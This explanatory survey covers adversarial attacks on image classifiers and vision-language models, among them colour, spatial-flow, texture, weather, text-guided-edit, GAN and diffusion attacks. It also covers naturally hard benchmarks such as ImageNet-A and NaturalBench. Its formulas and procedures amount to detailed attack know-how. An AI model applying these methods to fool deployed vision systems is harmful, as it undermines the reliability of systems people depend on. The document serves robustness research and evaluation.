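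$$x' = T(x-\mu_x)+\mu_H,\qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^{\top}=\Sigma_H$$

Here x is a pixel's colour in Lab, μ_x and Σ_x are the mean and covariance of the picture's colours, and μ_H and Σ_H are those of the blend. The covariance describes how widely the three channels vary and how they vary together. T is a 3 by 3 matrix. With a single channel, it would be the blend's standard deviation divided by the picture's, so standard deviations of 15 and 10 would give T = 1.5.

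The attack draws 50 blends and keeps the one that most misleads a surrogate model. It then uses gradient steps to adjust the nine entries of T, each by no more than 0.2. For a colour 30 units from the mean in one channel, changing one entry by 0.2 moves the result by up to 6 units. The attack runs this whole procedure ten times and uses the best result as the adversarial example.

Although the library is organised by object, one matrix recolours the entire picture, so a wall and a face that start the same colour end the same colour. Unlike ColorFool, the method does not protect skin. Hue and saturation shifts, cAdv and Natural Color Fool were among the attacks that failed Fazlija and colleagues' test with human viewers.

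With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 mislabelled 66.7% of the Natural Color Fool images and 22.9% of the ColorFool images. Much of Natural Color Fool's success comes from its library. In a test with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, removing the library cut the error rate on ResNet-18 from 57.7% to 24.6%.

### Errors that were there before the attack

Yuan and colleagues report how many of the 1,000 unaltered photographs each model mislabels, and for ResNet-50 the figure is 7.5%. Their attack rates include these errors. If e is the error rate before an attack and r the rate afterwards, and the attack corrects no mistakes, the share of correctly classified images that it spoils is

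$$\frac{r-e}{1-e}$$

Excluding images that ResNet-50 already mislabelled lowers the figure for Natural Color Fool only slightly, from 66.7% to 64.0%. The correction matters more for weak attacks. DeiT-S, a vision transformer, mislabelled 9.2% of the ColorFool images made on ResNet-18, but it had already mislabelled 5.8% of the originals. The attack changed the result for only about 3.6% of the images that DeiT-S had classified correctly.

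Shamsabadi and colleagues instead counted an attack as successful only if it changed the label the model gave the original image. Fazlija and colleagues went further and included only originals that the model classified correctly, because otherwise an attacker could claim success for an unchanged image. Success rates published under different rules therefore cannot be ranked together directly.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *SCA* (2024) reports results for ColorFool images made using MobileNet-v2, a small network, and tested on nine other models. The average error rate was 13.5%, compared with about 6.2% on the original images. An attack that works inside a diffusion model, also using MobileNet-v2, reached 54.4%.

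### Moving pixels instead of repainting them

Shape attacks keep a picture's colours and move them. For each pixel of the new image, the attack of Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, known as stAdv, chooses a flow vector (Δu, Δv), which points to the place in the original from which the pixel takes its colour. That place usually lies between pixels, so the method averages the four nearest ones:

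$$x'_i=\sum_{q\in N(u_i,v_i)} x_q\,(1-|u_i-u_q|)\,(1-|v_i-v_q|)$$

where (u_i, v_i) is the place the vector points to and N contains its four neighbours. A pixel that takes its colour from halfway between a black neighbour and a white one becomes mid-grey. If it was black before, it has changed by 0.5, about 16 times a budget of 8/255, yet the edge has moved by only half a pixel.

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 flow vectors, or 100,352 numbers, so this search is not much smaller than a search over pixels. A smoothness loss keeps the result natural. Xiao and colleagues minimise

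$$L_{\text{adv}}+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

with τ = 0.05. L_adv falls until the target class has the highest score. The sum runs over neighbouring pixels and penalises them for moving differently. Moving the whole picture by the same amount costs nothing, while tearing an outline apart costs a lot. The altered image looks like the original seen through slightly uneven glass.

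With full access to the model, stAdv made two networks give about 99% of CIFAR-10 images the wrong label chosen by the attacker. On a network adversarially trained on PGD noise, it succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the fast gradient sign method. Viewers who saw an ImageNet-type photograph beside its altered version for two seconds chose the altered one as more realistic 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

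The pixel movements clustered at the edges of objects. In a photograph of a bicycle, almost 90% of them fell on the bicycle, whichever class the attack aimed for. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that edges matter to the classifier. Some of this pattern would appear with any classifier, though, because moving pixels within an area of uniform colour doesn't change the picture.

### Adding another object's texture

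The texture attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, called tAdv, borrows a technique from artistic style transfer. It describes texture by which feature detectors in a network respond together:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_p f_i(p)\,f_j(p)$$

where f_i(p) is the response of detector i at position p. The sum over positions discards the layout of the scene and keeps information such as "fine stripes tend to occur with brown". In tAdv, the two detectors belong to neighbouring layers of VGG19, which gave more natural results than pairs from the same layer.

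The attack finds a photograph of the target class that resembles the victim image in the network's features. It then changes the victim image's pixels to bring the two images' G values closer together, with a small extra term that rewards the target label. It stops after 14 optimisation steps, before the picture begins to look like a painting.

On ResNet-50, the attack reached its target about 98% of the time with the standard weights. The extra term, the only one that uses the victim's output, was barely necessary. With its weight at zero, the success rate was 99.6% when the texture weight was 500, but only 25.0% when it was 250. Doubling the weight of the only remaining term does not change which image is best, so the difference must come from how far the optimiser gets in its few steps.

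These results fit the idea that ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. However, tAdv adjusts pixels directly, and its perturbations are mostly fine detail. Matching VGG19's internal statistics may also add non-robust features of the target class that ResNet-50 also uses but people can't see. A fairer test of visible texture would use a photographed or painted material made without using a classifier's gradients.

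### Weather as a set of controls

Graphics programs often model fog with the formula x′ = tx + (1 − t)A, where x and x′ are a pixel's values before and after the fog is added, A is the brightness of the fog, and t is the share of light that gets through. With A = 0.9 and t = 0.6, a dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.48. This change of 0.28 is about nine times as large as a limit of 8/255 per pixel would allow, yet a driver would see only ordinary mist.

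*A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) adds simulated rain to photographs to attack models that process images together with text. The attack adjusts how strongly a rain layer mixes with the photograph, then searches over the rain's intensity, direction, blur and density. It also changes the lighting by adding soft light sources. The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that tries a group of settings, scores them and draws the next group near the best ones. This kind of attack can only produce weather that its designers have written controls for.

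### Edits described in words

A text-guided image editor removes that limit because a sentence controls the edit. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses such an editor in its Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA). The attacker sees only the target model's confidence scores and can query the model at most 100 times per image.

Gemma 4 E4B, a model that handles text and images, receives the photograph, its correct label and a record of earlier attempts. It proposes one change of background, one of weather or atmosphere, and one of material or colour. FLUX.2, an image editor, carries out each instruction p on the photograph, which gives an edited image x_p. The victim then scores the result:

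$$J(p)=\max_{c\neq y}F_c(x_p)-F_y(x_p)$$

F_c is the victim classifier's confidence in class c. J is negative when the correct class y has the highest confidence and positive when a wrong class does.

Suppose the photograph shows a tractor, and the proposals are dense fog (J = −0.10), a snow-covered yard (−0.30) and bright yellow paint (−0.50). The next step, which Song, Go and Jung call the Greedy Explorer, starts with the highest-scoring proposal and adds the others in order of score. Here it first tries "dense fog and a snow-covered yard". If J rises to −0.02, it keeps the combination and adds the yellow paint. If J then reaches +0.05, the classifier has mislabelled the image after five queries. Otherwise, Gemma receives the scores and proposes more specific versions of the kind of edit that scored best, avoiding what the low-scoring edits had in common.

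When the classifier mislabels an edited image, Gemma compares the image with the original before the search can end, checking that the main object is unchanged and the edit is plausible. If Gemma rejects the image, it adds a sentence explaining why to the record for the next round.

| Victim | ASA success | Average queries when successful | Best rival's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
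| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and MambaVision builds on state-space layers, which process an image as a sequence. ASA's success within 15 queries on average shows that ordinary edits can mislead these models and that the models' scores are enough to find such edits. Its margin over the rivals is weaker evidence about the search itself, because most of the rivals come from work that keeps pixel changes within a norm limit, whereas ASA may replace the entire background.

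ASA images also fooled models that the attack did not query. Those made against Swin, a vision transformer, fooled ResNet-50 56.1% of the time and MambaVision 36.7% of the time. The attack takes about 26 seconds per image and needs no training of its own, but it relies on two large models trained by other developers.

### What counts as an error in an edited scene

An edit can make a second label correct. If an editor moves a dog to a beach and the classifier reports "seashore", an ImageNet class, that label accurately describes part of the picture. To guard against the clearest cases, Song, Go and Jung count a prediction as a failed attack if it matches another ImageNet class named in the instruction. Instructions named another class in 0.9–6.5% of the scenarios. Because the rule relies on class names, it would miss an instruction that asks for "a sandy beach".

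Images that the victim model had already misclassified do not seem to have inflated the success rates in the main test. The data set has 1,000 photographs, so success rates over the full set would be multiples of 0.1%. The reported rates include 87.22% and 89.34%, which implies that the rates for those models were calculated over fewer images, presumably the ones they had classified correctly.

The evaluation of naturalness used a model, Gemma, and a set of metrics. Gemma also wrote the instructions, so an edit that it wrongly considers harmless can pass both stages. ASA's NIMA score of 5.30 was close to ColorFool's 5.26 and the 5.38 of an attack inside a diffusion model, but NIMA scores had already failed to reflect the unrealistic colours of the ColorFool version without rules for sensitive regions. Another metric compares the original and edited images using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose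 vision network. ASA scored about 0.78, ColorFool 0.95 and the diffusion attack 0.53. These scores rank the attacks by how much of the scene they change, not by whether a person would accept the result.

### Reusing the instructions on new photographs

Song, Go and Jung also tested whether an instruction that works on one photograph works on others of the same class. They applied the successful instructions from the main test, unchanged, to 21,500 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 430 classes. For comparison, they did the same with instructions from a simpler version of ASA, which had neither the structured proposals and feedback nor the Greedy Explorer. The table gives the error rates, with an average over eleven victims.

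| Source of the instructions | ResNet-50 | Swin | MambaVision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Swin, simple | 33.4% | 27.5% | 25.1% | 31.1% |
| Attack on Swin, full | 49.5% | 36.7% | 31.6% | 43.4% |
| Attack on ConvNeXt, simple | 33.8% | 27.2% | 25.2% | 31.3% |
| Attack on ConvNeXt, full | 50.1% | 36.9% | 32.1% | 43.8% |
| Attack on Vision Mamba, simple | 28.8% | 22.5% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
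| Attack on Vision Mamba, full | 47.3% | 34.9% | 30.7% | 41.8% |

The simple instructions already gave average error rates of 27–31%. It is unclear how much of this the edits caused, because the stated rule counts every edited photograph that the victim mislabels, including those it had mislabelled before the edit, and divides by all 21,500. The standard ResNet-50 in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* has an accuracy of 76.15%, so its error rate is about 24% with no attack. The networks and the selection of classes may differ, so 24% is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that errors made before the edits could account for most of the 33% for simple instructions on ResNet-50.

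Subtracting the simple version's rate from the full version's does not fully remove the effect of the classifier's original errors. If an attack found no working instruction for a class, all 50 photographs of that class count as correctly classified, including any that were misclassified from the start. If the simple version covered 70% of the classes and the full version 95%, an original error rate of 24% would add about 17 points to the simple version's score and 23 to the full version's, a gap of 6 points before any edit had an effect. The actual gap on ResNet-50 is 16 to 19 points, so better instructions probably explain some of it, but not necessarily all.

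Two controls would show whether the requested change causes the errors. One is to count only photographs that the classifier got right before the edit. The other is to run the same photographs through the editor with a neutral instruction, such as a slight change of lighting, because redrawing a picture may cause errors by itself.

The choice of source model made little difference. Swin had an error rate of 36.7% with instructions found by attacking Swin itself and 36.9% with those found by attacking ConvNeXt. ResNet-50 made more errors than Swin with every set of instructions, even the set made for Swin. These results fit a simple explanation, that some scenes are hard for image classifiers in general and that weaker classifiers fail on more of them. If each instruction instead exploited a weakness peculiar to its source model, it should work best on that model.

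## Which unmodified photographs do models misread?

Classifiers misread some unedited photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 such photographs. Most classifiers of the time got fewer than one in ten right, while the best models now score above 90%.

### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake, such as labelling a Persian cat "candle". They left out classes that tend to overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes that often appear in the background, such as "valley". They then downloaded photographs that users had labelled on sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations.

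Two ResNet-50 networks each classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if the networks labelled any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common, so the researchers kept at most 15 photographs of each. Finally, they picked out clear photographs that showed only one of the classes. For dragonflies, these steps reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, then to 1,452 and finally to 80, although hundreds more would have been suitable.

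This method is called adversarial filtering. Researchers had already used it on text datasets to remove only the examples that models found easiest, whereas ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest.

### A low score by construction

Selecting test photographs because a model misreads them lowers that model's score, however good the model is. Suppose models A and B each misread 100 of the same 1,000 photographs and share 80 of these errors. On a test set made of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 20%. On a test set made of B's errors, the scores are reversed, although the two models are equally accurate on the full 1,000 photographs.

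The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.00% on ImageNet-A in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021). This score doesn't measure how often ResNet-50 errs on ordinary photographs, because ImageNet-A was filtered to remove photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Other models' scores are more informative. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%, the deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 28.2%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, so these models shared most of the errors of the networks used for filtering. The filter still favours designs that differ from ResNet-50, so small differences between models are hard to interpret.

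Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. They trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of the dataset, a few thousand images, and found no clear improvement on the rest. Training first on a collection about ten times the size of ImageNet raised accuracy to 11.4%.

### The shark on the sand

A shortcut cue is a pattern that predicts the label in the training photographs but is not part of the object. Suppose that nearly all of a model's training photographs of sharks show open water, while many of its sea lions lie on beaches. A much simplified model might score the two classes like this, where each cue is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

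$$\text{shark} = 2\cdot\text{body} + 3\cdot\text{water} \qquad\qquad \text{sea lion} = 1\cdot\text{body} + 2\cdot\text{sand}$$

For a photograph of a shark in the sea, the model gives "shark" a score of 5 and "sea lion" a score of 1. When the same shark lies on sand, "shark" scores 2 and "sea lion" scores 3, so the model gives the wrong answer. The shark's body adds as much to each score as it did before, so the change comes from the background. An ordinary test set would not reveal the problem, because its sharks are in the water too.

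Using the water as a clue is reasonable up to a point, since most sharks are in water and people also use surroundings to recognise things. The model errs because it gives the water more weight than the animal.

Real classifiers make similar mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues saw models associate feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Li and colleagues observed that stingrays in ImageNet are mostly in water, but some in ImageNet-A lie on the shore. A ResNeXt-50 network labelled one ImageNet-A stingray "volcano" with 87.8% confidence and gave "stingray" only 3%. The Grad-CAM map for "volcano" highlighted the animal's surroundings. Li and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 ImageNet-A photographs by eye and judged that the highlighted area missed the object entirely in about 70% of the misread ones. They also tested the effect of the background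 directly.

### Separating shortcuts from other causes

Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and Li and colleagues ran classifiers on the cropped images. AdvProp, in the last row, is a training method that uses adversarial images as additional examples.

| Classifier | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
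| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger in the network's input. When Li and colleagues kept the object's size roughly constant, ResNet-50 scored 16.9%, so about two-thirds of its gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlargement. However, ResNet-50 started at zero because of the filter, so almost any change to the photographs would have raised its score. The other networks' gains are better evidence. EfficientNet-B7 gained 11 points even though Li and colleagues gave it smaller inputs for the cropped images to offset the enlargement. Cropping removes distracting objects along with misleading scenery, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of clutter and shortcuts.

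On ordinary photographs, by contrast, cropping lowers accuracy. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and drew boxes around the objects. EVA-02, a strong classifier, was 91.4% accurate on whole photographs and 80.6% on crops of the largest object. Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 69.8%. Part of each drop occurs because crops are scored more strictly, since a label for any object in a whole photograph counts as correct. Still, the surroundings usually seem to help, and ImageNet-A has an unusually high share of photographs in which they mislead.

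To study unusual poses and partly hidden objects, Li and colleagues made a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus. They left out very small objects, cropped the other photographs so that each object filled a typical share of the picture, and again removed those that ResNet-50 could recognise. On the remaining 3,286, EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6%. Two people who saw 600 of them scored 79.5% and 76.7%, and at least one of the two was right on 92%. Poses, lighting and hidden parts probably explain much of the gap between the network and the people, because cropping left less background. In one example, a red fox in an unusual position was labelled "flamingo". The human scores also depend on knowing 200 classes, and two other volunteers failed a qualifying test on ordinary photographs.

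Some apparent errors are faults in the test. Li and colleagues removed 127 photographs (1.7%) that showed several classes, had a wrong label or were unrecognisable even to volunteers who knew the label. One photograph labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. Volkov and colleagues estimated that at least 433 photographs (5.8%) had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, a model that matches images with text, gave the same answer on 3,541 ImageNet-A photographs, and that answer contradicted the official label 14.8% of the time. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, shared answers were wrong 2.57% of the time, judged by the new labels. Applying the difference of 12.23 percentage points to the 3,541 photographs gives 433.

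Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound if the models behave the same way on both sets. That assumption is doubtful. ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen because they mislead classifiers, so two models may well agree on a wrong answer more often on that set. If they do, some of the 433 labels are correct.

ImageNet itself has similar faults. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of its validation labels to be wrong and found that a third of the photographs show more than one class. Scoring GPT-5.4 against their new labels raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.6%, so the old labels accounted for nearly a fifth of its apparent errors.

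### ImageNet-A in 2025 and 2026

Large models trained on images with captions have mostly solved ImageNet-A. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 92.6%, and a large version of SigLIP2 scored 90.5%. Both classify a photograph by comparing it with the written class names, without further training on ImageNet's labels. If 5.8% of the labels really are wrong, a perfect classifier would score only about 94%, so there is little room left to improve.

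Size made a large difference, with the smallest Perception Encoder scoring 62.4% and the middle one 89.0%. All three learned from 5.4 billion captioned images from public sources. Li and colleagues had warned that such collections may overlap with ImageNet-A, whose photographs also come from the internet. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on the test images.

The evidence for general multimodal models is less direct because it comes from how often two models agree, not how often they are correct. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2 gave the same label to 47% of ImageNet-A photographs, compared with 68% for ImageNetV2, a test set that closely follows ImageNet's collection method. ImageNet-A is therefore probably still harder than ordinary photographs for at least one of the two models. However, GPT-5.4 is also weaker than SigLIP2 at choosing among ImageNet's labels for ordinary photographs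 (77.6% vs. 89.0%).

### Questions that a model can answer without looking

A model that answers questions about images can also guess the answer from the question alone. For example, an older benchmark includes the question "Is there a black giraffe in the image?", for which "no" is the common-sense answer. *NaturalBench* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, trained on questions and answers from six such benchmarks without their images, scored well above chance. It sometimes matched LLaVA-1.5, which had access to the images.

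NaturalBench pairs two photographs with two questions so that a model can't get every answer right without using the photographs. A question such as "Are the two people looking in the same direction?" has the answer "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other, and the second question has the opposite answers. A model that ignores the photographs answers each question the same way for both, so it gets only two of the four answers right.

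The researchers searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs in which CLIP and similar models matched one photograph with the other's caption. ChatGPT then wrote questions from the two captions, and the researchers kept an answer only if two human annotators agreed on it. The English part has 7,600 combinations of image and question, in 1,900 groups of four.

Group accuracy is the share of groups with all four answers correct. If the four answers were independent, it would equal single-question accuracy raised to the fourth power, which the last column gives for comparison.

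| | Single questions | Group accuracy | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 92.1% | 90.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 47.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 68.9% | 14.8% | 22.5% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The 37-point gap in group accuracy between people and o3 corresponds to a gap of about 11 points on single questions. LLaVA-1.5's group accuracy is well below the figure expected from its single-question accuracy, as it would be if the model often gave the same answer for both photographs. o3 has no such shortfall. This comparison is rough because some groups are harder than others, which raises group accuracy and can hide a small bias.

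A further test supports this explanation for the weaker models. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two answers, then moved the cut-off between them so that the model gave each answer to two of the four combinations. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. It had often assigned "yes" a higher probability for the correct photograph, even when it would have answered "yes" to both. This correction requires knowing how the photographs are paired, so it would not work on a single question in normal use.

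Results from 2026 mostly concern smaller open models. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026), the best of eleven models, InternVL-3.0-8B, answered 79.8% of single questions correctly. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) reports that training on NaturalBench pairs raised the group accuracy of eight open models by about 5 to 10 points. Stronger models have appeared since the 2025 scores for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap between people and the best models is probably smaller now.

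### Is "adversarial" the right word?

These photographs resemble deliberate attacks in some ways. Errors found with one network transfer to others, as they do when an attacker uses a surrogate model. Shortcut cues also resemble the non-robust features behind many pixel attacks, since both predict the label during training and fail on inputs chosen to exploit them. However, people can see shortcut cues, and adversarial training, the usual defence against pixel attacks, does not remove them. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 1.68% accuracy on ImageNet-A, slightly below the 2.17% of an ordinary ResNet-50.

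Hendrycks and colleagues quote a definition of adversarial examples that requires an attacker to have "intentionally designed" the input. A dragonfly photograph taken for iNaturalist doesn't meet that requirement. In *natural adv examples*, the page that accompanies the dataset, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues describe the images as having "no adversarial modifications". They argue that the word "adversarial" still applies because someone can choose real images adversarially.

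A real attack can succeed with a well-chosen photograph that nobody has modified. About 11% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs passed the ResNet-50 filter, so an attacker who needed any misread dragonfly would have had to try about nine photographs on average. Some of the 11% were presumably unclear or mislabelled, so finding a convincing picture would take longer. Image generators can now produce such scenes on request.

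"Adversarial" is therefore a fair description of how ImageNet-A was selected, though "adversarially filtered", which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, is more exact. The word fits NaturalBench less well, because the NaturalBench paper says the benchmark targets no particular question-answering model. The selection still wasn't neutral, since the pairs had to confuse CLIP-type models, and many of the tested models, including LLaVA-1.5, use a CLIP network to process images. The word is least useful for misread photographs that nobody selected, because the formal definition counts all of them as adversarial, which makes the term another name for ordinary test error.

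## How do generative models produce adversarial images?

A generative model turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Most codes produce images that resemble the model's training images, so an attacker can search over codes instead of pixels. The generator replaces the norm limit because it confines the search to images it can produce.

### Searching the codes of a GAN

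The first attacks of this kind used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator trains against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched around an existing image x. A generator G doesn't reveal which code would reproduce a given picture, so they trained another network, the inverter I, to estimate it. The adversarial image is G(z\*), where

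$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\,\lVert z-I(x)\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad f(G(z))\neq f(x)$$

The attack draws 5,000 random codes close to I(x), generates their images and submits them to the classifier f. If no label changes, it widens the search slightly and tries again. It needs only the classifier's labels. For handwritten digits, each code has 64 numbers. In one example, the attack dimmed the vertical stroke of a 5, and LeNet, an early image network, classified the result as a 3.

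Zhao and colleagues also attacked a classifier that separates churches from towers. To change "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. The last change shows a gap in the method, which requires the classifier's answer to change but doesn't require the correct answer to stay the same. "Tower" may be a fair label for a picture that now contains one.

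Song and colleagues generated images from scratch with a GAN that also takes a class as input. For an intended class y and a wrong label ỹ, their search minimises

$$-\log f(\tilde y\mid g(z,y))\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^{0}|-\epsilon,\,0\big)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y\mid g(z,y))$$

The first term pushes the victim towards the wrong label. The second penalises moving any of the code's m numbers more than ε from a random start z⁰, so that different starts give different pictures. The third requires c, a classifier trained with the GAN, to still assign the image to the intended class. This works only if c and the victim make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed.

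Researchers attacked two digit classifiers that have mathematical guarantees against small perturbations, using 1,000 generated images per digit. Every image fooled its classifier. Five crowd workers then labelled each image to test whether people saw the intended digit. The majority chose the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. For images meant to show a 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The same procedure gave the right answer for 99.6% of ordinary digits, so the errors came from the generated images rather than the workers.

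### Denoising and guidance

Most later attacks use diffusion models, which generate varied photographs more reliably than GANs. During training, a known amount of random noise ε is added to an image x₀:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so x_t changes from a clean image to pure noise. A network ε_θ learns to predict the noise in x_t, which gives an estimate of the clean image:

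$$\hat x_0=\Big(x_t-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\Big)\Big/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

To generate an image, a common method called DDIM starts from pure noise. At each step it estimates the clean image, then adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.7, ᾱ_t is 0.64 and the network predicts noise of 0.5. The estimated clean value is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.5. If ᾱ is 0.9216 at the next step, the pixel becomes 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.62. Stable Diffusion, which many of these attacks use, runs this process on a compressed version of the image and decodes the result into pixels.

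A text prompt controls the content through guidance. The network predicts the noise with the prompt y and without it (∅), and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With a guidance weight of ω = 7.5, predictions of 0.5 without the prompt and 0.4 with it give 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.25. An older form of guidance uses the gradient of a separate classifier, and an attacker can use the model under attack as that classifier.

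### Guiding the sampler with the victim's gradient

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, combined the two kinds of guidance. The prompt asks for the true class y, while the victim's gradient pushes towards a wrong label ỹ. In terms of the predicted noise, each step uses

$$\hat\epsilon=\tilde\epsilon-s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(\tilde y\mid x_t)$$

where s sets the strength of the attack and p_f is the victim's probability for the wrong label. If the prompt is "burger" and ỹ is "banana", the diffusion model draws a burger while the gradient makes small corrections that raise the victim's score for "banana". Adding the two is justified if the true class and the victim's label are independent once the image is known.

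Dai and colleagues criticised earlier attacks that insert PGD steps into sampling, such as AdvDiffuser, for lacking this kind of justification and producing unrealistic images. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) found in *VENOM* that AdvDiff also often altered images too much, despite its derivation. Their attack switches the guidance off as soon as the partly denoised image fools the victim model, and on again if later denoising undoes the effect.

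*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) adds two things to this design. It can take the main object from a reference photograph and blend it in through a saliency mask at every step, much as AdvDiffuser does. It also improves its starting noise. After generating an image, it calculates which changes would raise the victim's score for the target, adds them to the noise it started from and generates the image again.

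With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv images fooled nine other models 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff. The gap was wider with VGG19 (50.9% vs. 43.7%), but about 70% of that gain came from two of the nine attacked models, both MLP-Mixers. Huang and Tang also give the classifier the noisy, half-finished image. In the image-retrieval version of their attack, they use the estimated clean image instead, because models trained on clean images respond to it more normally, and the same reasoning applies to classifiers.

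### Starting from a photograph

To alter a particular photograph, an attacker needs the code that reproduces it. DDIM steps add no new randomness, so the attacker can find this code by running them approximately in reverse from the photograph, adding the predicted noise instead of removing it. Denoising the code nearly rebuilds the photograph, and denoising a slightly changed code produces an altered version.

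According to Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, ACA reverses the whole denoising process and adjusts the resulting noise to raise a surrogate model's loss. Backpropagation through every denoising step would need a lot of memory, so ACA calculates the gradient only at the end of the chain and multiplies it by a constant, as if the steps in between changed only its size.

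DiffAttack reverses only the last few denoising steps and keeps the result close to the original. Early steps determine a picture's layout and late ones its details, so DiffAttack mainly changes details, whereas ACA can change the scene. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which ACA added an extra aircraft to one photograph and redrew the surroundings of a van and a tank, while DiffAttack's images stayed close to the originals.

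AdvPP, which Zhang, Zhang and Wischik published in 2024, treats the attack as sampling from a probability distribution. Chen and colleagues write it as a product of two terms:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\;\propto\;e^{-c\,L(x,\tilde y)}\;\cdot\;e^{-d(x_{\text{orig}},\,x)}$$

L is small when the victim gives the wrong label ỹ, and d is small when x resembles the original. An image must do reasonably well on both to be likely. Suppose there are only three candidates:

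| Candidate | Victim loss L | Distance d | Probability at c = 1 | Probability at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 6 | 0 | 4.7% | 73.0% |
| Slightly altered version | 1 | 2 | 94.6% | 26.9% |
| Unrelated picture of the target | 0 | 8 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

At c = 1, the sampler nearly always picks the slightly altered version, but at c = 0.2 it usually returns the original, which doesn't fool the classifier. In practice, AdvPP replaces the distance term with a diffusion model that reconstructs the original, and spreads the victim term over the denoising steps. Each step then adds the victim classifier's gradient to the ordinary denoising result, almost as in AdvDiff. The main difference is that AdvPP's diffusion model steers the image towards one particular picture, while AdvDiff's steers it towards any picture of the true class.

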